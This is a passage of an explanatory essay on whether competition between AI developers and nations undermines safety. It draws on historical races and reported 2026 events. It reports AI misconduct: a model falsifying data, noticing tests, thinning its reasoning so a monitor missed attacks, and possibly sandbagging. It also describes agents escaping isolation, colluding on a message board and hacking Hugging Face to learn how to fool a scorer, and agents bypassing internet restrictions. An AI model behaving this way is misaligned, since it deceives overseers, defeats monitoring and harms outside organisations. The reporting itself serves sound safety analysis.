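Nearly all these models depend heavily on how much better it is to win than to come second. In the two-developer game, the loser gets nothing. If the winner instead gets 75 and the loser 25, the developers are certain to race only when $L$ is below 120, down from 290, and certain to be careful when it is above 290, down from 630. If they split the prize equally, neither has any reason to race, however large or small the loss from a disaster.

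So far the AI industry looks more like a race in which the losers also get something. Several companies sell similar models, and customers can switch when a better one comes out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as an open question and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that firms could agree, before anyone knows who will win, to share the profits. In theory, such an agreement can lead every firm to choose complete safety and leave them all better off.

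Recursive self-improvement could give the winner a much larger share of the prize. If a company a few months ahead could use its AI to develop better AI faster than its rivals could, a small lead might become permanent. Developers' belief in this possibility is enough to cause a race, even if they are wrong.

The other doubtful assumption is that more safety always means less speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses one unit of performance for each unit of safety it adds, but some safety research also makes products better. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of language models' answers to train the models to follow instructions, a technique that came partly from research on making AI do what people want. People preferred the answers of one such model to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. Other companies soon adopted the technique, and no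 company had to sacrifice sales to use it.

The same technique also helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's success brought far more money and competition into the field. Even a safety method with no downside for the developer can therefore speed up a race. Precautions that take time also shrink a developer's lead.

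## What have technology races done to safety in practice?

The race models depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how badly each side wants to win, but past races offer another kind of evidence. Rivalry can lead people to start a dangerous project, to continue it after the original reason has gone, and to work carelessly. Historians and official investigators have found good evidence about why people started and continued such projects. They have found much less about why people were careless, because organisations without rivals have accidents too, which makes it hard to tell whether rivalry was the cause.

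### Rivals who weren't there

The United States began the Manhattan Project because physicists, many of them refugees, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. Work at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, continued as before. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

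Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he saw no further reason to race. In a 1985 memoir, he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. These are one man's recollections after forty years, but the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so the rivalry with Germany that started the project does not explain why it was finished.

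Hurry did affect the first test. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that he had been under "incredible pressure" to hold it before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. A 2010 study for the US Centers for Disease Control found that the army neither warned nor evacuated the people who lived nearby. The army wanted to keep the bomb secret, however, and a slower project might have withheld warnings for the same reason. Both of the laboratory's fatal accidents with plutonium cores happened after Japan had announced its surrender, when physicists were still bringing the parts together by hand.

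American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s was based on a mistaken estimate. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball traces that number largely to bargaining between the White House, the armed forces and Congress.

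In this case rivalry led fairly directly to danger. The air force worried that a surprise missile attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some of them in the air around the clock, armed with hydrogen bombs. One bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two bombs. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The bomb's poor safety design was a separate engineering failure, but the armed bombers were in the air because of the race. The air force stopped these flights in 1968, after two more crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland.

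The Soviet biological weapons programme is an unusual case because it expanded after the United States had publicly ended its own. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its work through Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe several motives in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Soviet officials widely assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty provided for no inspections that could have shown them they were wrong. Leading biologists also stood to gain, because military money could revive their field, which the Stalin-era agronomist Trofim Lysenko had ruined.

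In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. That mistake could happen in any badly run factory, but secrecy made the accident worse, because the authorities blamed contaminated meat and hid the real source from the doctors treating the victims.

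All these people were racing against a rival who was far behind or had stopped. Accurate information about the rival might have prevented some of the danger if it had come early. In both American cases it came after the projects already had staff, budgets and political supporters, and it changed very little.

### The 737 MAX

Commercial rivalry has a better-documented case in the Boeing 737 MAX. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites it as a clear precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020 after staff collected about 600,000 pages of records, supports much of Newswire's interpretation.

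Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal customer, prepared to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. It also promised airlines that pilots would need no simulator training for the new model, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots did need it. That gave Boeing a strong reason to play down the software, and most pilots didn't know it existed until after the new model's first crash.

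The crashes also had other causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a miscalibrated replacement sensor and gaps in the maintenance records. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

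Airbus is the closest comparison. It competed with Boeing in the same market, and its new A320 had no such disaster, so competition alone can't explain the crashes. But Boeing had fallen behind, which fits the experiment in the previous section, where the fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices. The disaster eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the possibility of such a loss hadn't deterred the company.

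### Why biologists could stop

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different species. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into formal guidelines in 1976.

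Stopping was comparatively easy for them. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiments. The field was small, and most of its laboratories depended on public funders who could withdraw funding. Safer methods were feasible, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outdoors. Nobody had a product to sell, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

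Biologists did compete, often fiercely, for discoveries and prizes, and the rules came under strain once the rewards grew. In 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it later destroyed the material and started again. Soviet scientists had also attended Asilomar, while Biopreparat was secretly preparing to use the same techniques.

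Most biologists now think the experiments were much less dangerous than they seemed in 1974, so we can't credit the restraint at Asilomar with preventing a disaster. But Asilomar is evidence that competing scientists can stop together for some months if the request is narrow and their funders support it. AI companies have far more money at stake, and many of the experiments they might stop are ones that lead to their next product.

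### What the companies wrote down

The clearest sign of rivalry in AI is in the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice organisation that also makes podcasts about AI, paraphrases this rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk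 of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the clause is sensible for some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company adds little safety by refusing. The reasoning is much weaker for the danger that a company loses control of its own system, because every poorly controlled system adds a separate risk. If every developer adopted the clause, the rest could also lower their safety standards to just above those of the least careful one. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its short safety case for GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had broadly released.

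Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

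Investigators had to reconstruct the effect of rivalry on Boeing from internal records, whereas Anthropic gave rivalry as its reason for changing its promise. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once doing so became expensive, so the change may have removed a real safeguard or only an unrealistic one.

### Did testers fail to establish that Astra was safe?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that it was the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking ability. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

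The claim has some basis in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a nearly final version and found little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because Astra did this so often and the testing period was so short, the low rates were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned.

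That judgement came from one tester and covered one question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more definite findings, some of them worse. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. It warned that Astra might behave differently outside a simulation.

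80,000 Hours also says that the main ways of checking a model have started to fail, which is mostly right. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A second monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. It is harder to spot a model deliberately doing badly on tests, and OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't do so reliably if Astra tried to hide it.

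OpenAI defends itself in its *Safety overview* (2026) by saying that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all customer use in which Astra operates software tools. A critic replies in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that a model faking good behaviour could pass many of the published tests. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

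Comparing Astra with Sol is also a weak test of safety, because Astra can do more damage. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure is three times as harmful, expected harm rises by 50%.

A fair version of the accusation is that OpenAI went ahead, with extra protections, even though nobody had established that Astra was aligned and one outside tester had made clear that its own results did not establish this. It is harder to say whether rivalry was the reason. The three-day test looks like the product of a deadline, but a three-month test might not have settled whether Astra was aligned either, since the model could often recognise a test. Settling that would take better methods, and a company with no competitors could more easily wait for them.

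### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though no one had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could attack software, using computers meant to be cut off from the internet. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out through flaws in an internal service.

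Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

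Impossible tasks led to the attack. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's account emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to steal, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

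Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that there were warnings before the incident. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board |
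| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline and closed the known gaps |
| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed hacking tests |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

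Ordinary error and weak containment are enough to explain what happened. The test contained impossible tasks, the supposedly isolated agents shared a service, and staff who saw part of the problem did not alert the right people. OpenAI also had protections that it hadn't applied. It later found in experiments that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the setup that ChatGPT customers use. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

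Competition could still have caused some of these errors. A company in a hurry might be reluctant to stop a test in June, restart a test two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, or delay extending its monitoring to every internal experiment. The published evidence is equally consistent with competitive pressure and simple misjudgement.

The independent investigation doesn't settle the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the period METR could examine. METR focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, and its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report marks it. METR therefore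 studied why the agents attacked, not why managers let the tests continue. The House committee learned about Boeing's motives from internal messages, but no outsider has published comparable evidence about OpenAI's motives.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. A problem that several rivals share may come from their rivalry, or from their using similar methods on systems that nobody yet knows how to contain.

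### When companies stopped

If competition made restraint impossible, none of the following would have happened.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that lacked stricter controls | Signs that Astra might reach the Critical level |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the findings on Astra |
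| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks | Its models' own break-ins |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got round an internet restriction |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

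OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) are the sources for two of the August decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date on which the largest run resumed. The table's trigger for the September pause comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The source for the shelved release is Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story.

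OpenAI made sacrifices to take these precautions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as having "incurred great cost", and outside experts told the magazine that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Astra will also prevent businesses and government agencies from doing some legitimate work to repair their own security weaknesses.

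The August pause also shows that a written rule can have an effect. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI stopped work that lacked them before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it paused part of its training in August anyway. A company's published policy is evidently an imperfect guide to what it will do when it is alarmed.

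The pauses were limited, however. OpenAI writes that the first one "did not halt all research", and smaller training runs continued. Astra came out less than four weeks after the announcement that it would slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however many weeks that takes. The article warns that nothing guarantees companies will take that time, and lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI.

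Most of the pauses also followed an incident that threatened the company itself. A company whose agents attack another business risks lawsuits, regulatory action and embarrassment, and the agents may attack its own systems next. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts restraint in such cases, when the danger to a firm's own profits is large enough. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if the harm fell mainly on other people or was years away.

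OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company acted after test results instead of a public disaster and withheld a finished or nearly finished product. But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available. A company with nothing competitive to sell, as Boeing in 2011 feared it would be, might have decided differently.

### What is missing without a world where nobody raced

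These cases show that believing they are in a race can lead people to start a dangerous project or weaken a safety rule. The physicists of 1939 and Anthropic in 2026 gave rivalry as their reason at the time, though they could have given others. The cases can't show what share of accidents would not have happened without a race.

Suppose that 15% of hurried projects and 10% of unhurried ones have a serious accident. Hurry then causes a third of the accidents in hurried projects. If only 3% of unhurried projects have a serious accident, hurry causes four-fifths of them. Nobody knows the accident rate for unhurried frontier AI projects, because every leading laboratory has competitors.

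Famous cases also give a biased sample, since official inquiries follow disasters. A list of races chosen for their accidents would omit the 2020 race to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, which was intense and involved both companies and governments. That September, nine of the companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. The same week, AstraZeneca, one of the front-runners, halted its trials worldwide because one participant had fallen ill. Each company knew that its rivals would also have to satisfy a regulator before selling a vaccine.

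Comparisons within a case are more useful than the case as a whole. Boeing and Airbus competed in the same market from different positions, and molecular biologists worked under similar rules before and after insulin became commercially valuable. Both comparisons suggest that precautions suffer most when a competitor is behind and the reward is close. But each comparison rests on only two examples, which also differ in many other ways.

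AI companies could provide much better evidence. They keep records of safety alerts, who decided whether to stop a test, and how long each stoppage lasted. Outsiders with access to those records could check whether staff were less willing to stop a test in the weeks after a rival released a stronger model.

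## Can anyone slow down without losing to a less careful rival?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival that cares less about safety. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously therefore conclude that careful developers should move at least fast enough to stay ahead.

The best-known version of this argument is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay about the race to superintelligence. He expects the first country to build it to gain a decisive military advantage, and he wants that country to be the United States rather than China. He also thinks a lead makes the work safer, because a country can stop for six months to fix an alignment problem if it is two years ahead, but not if it is only two months ahead.

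Amodei shares much of this view. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies have to lead so they can shape the rules for these systems, and that their advantage in computing power makes that lead possible.

The US government makes a simpler version of the argument, in which the lead is the goal rather than a way to gain time for safety work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects examples. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", aims for global dominance. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the military that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

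For the argument to work, three more things have to be true:

1. The leader is more careful than its rival.
2. The leader spends its lead on safety.
3. The contest does not make the rival faster.

How much risk the leader can add by racing, without raising the overall risk, depends heavily on how much more careful it is than its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if the United States paces itself and still finishes first, and a 30% risk if China finishes first. Pacing gives the United States a 70% chance of finishing first, and racing gives it 95%. The overall risk with pacing is $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 30 = 23\%$. Racing is safer only if it adds less than about 2.6 percentage points to the 20% risk. If the risk were 60% when China finishes first, racing could add up to 10.5 points before it stopped being safer.

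That 60% could include outcomes other than accidents, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to lead to such a dictatorship can therefore accept a good deal of haste.

The evidence on whether China or the US is more careful is mixed. Chinese companies seem to release models soon after training them, and most let anyone download their best models, which makes it easy to remove safeguards. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and Hegseth's instruction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the US government would use a lead to improve alignment.

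At least one company has used its lead to slow down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article about Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. No one has said how large a lead a country would need before it slowed down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that no one had a clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better, and a government that believes this will never use its lead to slow down.

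### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as saying six to nine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of seven months, based on public release dates, from the research group Epoch AI. It adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that the gap could be growing to nine months, as the United States closed loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia.

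The gap would be about twice as long if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (a technique called distillation), buy older training data at a discount and read about methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of 13 months. Distillation alone cuts that lead by about half.

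So the third assumption is partly false. When American companies go faster, they also pull their rivals along.

This matters for how long the United States could afford to slow down. Amodei wrote in September, in a passage Qian quotes, that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Let $L$ be the lead in months, and let $u$ and $c$ be the American and Chinese rates of progress as a share of today's, assuming the two are now equal. China catches up after $L/(c-u)$ months, and by then the United States has delayed its own progress by

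$$D = L\,\frac{1-u}{c-u}.$$

If China keeps its present pace, the available delay equals the United States' lead of seven months, however much the United States slows. If the United States halves its pace and China, with less to copy, drops to three-quarters of its own, the delay rises to 14 months. If China slowed as much as the United States did, it would never catch up.

Nobody knows how much China would slow. Its government could spend more, and its researchers would have more reason to look for their own methods, but chips would still be scarce. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so American companies could give up half of their research computing power and fall back by about three months. That is nearly half of today's lead, but the American companies would regain some of it because their rivals would have weaker models to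 copy. ChinaTalk reasonably concludes that slowing down is more compatible with staying ahead than most people think.

Theft could make all these numbers misleading. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already copying American companies' model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A country that can steal the newest model isn't effectively seven months behind. Better security is therefore one of the few measures that help both those who want to race and those who want to slow down.

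### Does racing create the rival it fears?

In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that China was not really racing towards superintelligence. According to the post, Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it plans to follow one or two years behind and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. A government that believed in an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to accept being two years behind when one happened.

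If this is right, American talk of a race for global dominance could persuade Beijing to enter one. The United States has raced against a largely imaginary threat before, during the missile gap. But it is hard to know what Chinese leaders privately believe, and dramatic progress in the year since that article may by itself have changed their minds.

Export controls slow China down in the short run, but they also push its companies to find substitutes. The Chinese company Zhipu has reportedly postponed new models because it cannot get enough advanced chips, while DeepSeek is moving to chips from Huawei. The controls could give American developers more time now and leave them with a more independent rival in the 2030s.

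### Threatening to sabotage the winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues instead that a large lead would give rivals a reason to attack. A country that sees its rival approaching superintelligence has a strong motive to stop the project, because the rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The threatened country could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

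Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country rushes to build superintelligence, because each knows that doing so would provoke sabotage. They think the great powers are already in this standoff, and that a secretive American crash programme, of the kind Aschenbrenner foresees, would invite attack.

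Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants the largest possible lead, because in their account the leader becomes less secure as it pulls away. But the deterrent is less reliable than the nuclear one. A country can see that another has launched missiles and then retaliate. Here it would have to attack before any harm had occurred, based on a guess about how well its rival's software works. Recursive self-improvement would also be hard to detect, because the data centres would look the same from outside. A government would act too late if it underestimated the software, and might start an unnecessary war if it overestimated it. Sabotage would also only delay the project, unless the two sides used the time to reach an agreement.

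### From a staff petition to a speed limit

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools but, unlike the signers of the 2023 open letter, did not ask anyone to stop.

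In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are good subjects for study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on common limits with their governments' help, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic committed itself only to bringing in the evaluators.

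The other companies' answers varied. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. Axios reported that President Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

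The United States and China nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. According to CBS News, Trump had said days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

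Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. OpenAI's leaders published a reply within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) presents it alongside Amodei's plan.

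| Date in 2026 | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, and Altman promises the same for OpenAI |
| 25 September | US–China announcement | The two governments report incidents to each other and hold talks |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce this |
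| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic delays its next big training run by at least six weeks and waits 14 days before using new frontier models in capabilities research |
| 30 November | OpenAI's statement | A proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become |

Only Anthropic's promises of 30 November directly limit anyone's speed, and they apply to Anthropic alone. Google released four Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

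### Pace, pause or neither

Amodei wants democracies to slow down while keeping their lead, and he would tighten export controls on chips to give them more time to do so. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He wants an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its pace, American companies could not slow down that much and stay ahead. They might if China also slowed because it lacked models to copy, or if export controls lengthened their lead, but neither is certain. International agreement is the third step of his September plan, but he discusses it only briefly in November.

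This is the AI Futures Project's main objection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that it will probably take many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than that. His group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, their last resort would be fairly close to Amodei's preferred plan: they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, and look for ways to slow China too.

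The group's own proposal for such a deal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a bit like a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the same two countries would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while people kept using today's safe systems. The researchers admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

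In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof raises a technical objection to pausing early. He argues that nobody can predict exactly when slowing down will matter most, and that a pause that ends too soon may leave no more time, or even less, for the critical months. He prefers restrictions that governments can tighten as they learn more. Lifland's group wants the early pause mainly to allow time for a negotiation, so this objection is stronger if the talks fail than if they succeed.

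The Trump administration opposes slowing down. That makes sense for someone who thinks that catastrophic risk from AI is small, or that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Sacks said of the lead that "every month counts", and if he is right, even a short delay would hurt the US. But the administration rarely says how large it thinks the risk is, and without that estimate nobody can tell whether the speed is worth it.

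80,000 Hours reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. It also reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and that several Republican senators favour stronger rules. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a speed limit on AI like Amodei's, an override would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so such a law is unlikely to pass soon without the president's consent.

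In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise the Institute for Progress's plan to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. The government would specify in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them reasons to move resources to safer work. Fist, Khan and colleagues remain unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

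### Does a speed limit protect the companies that ask for it?

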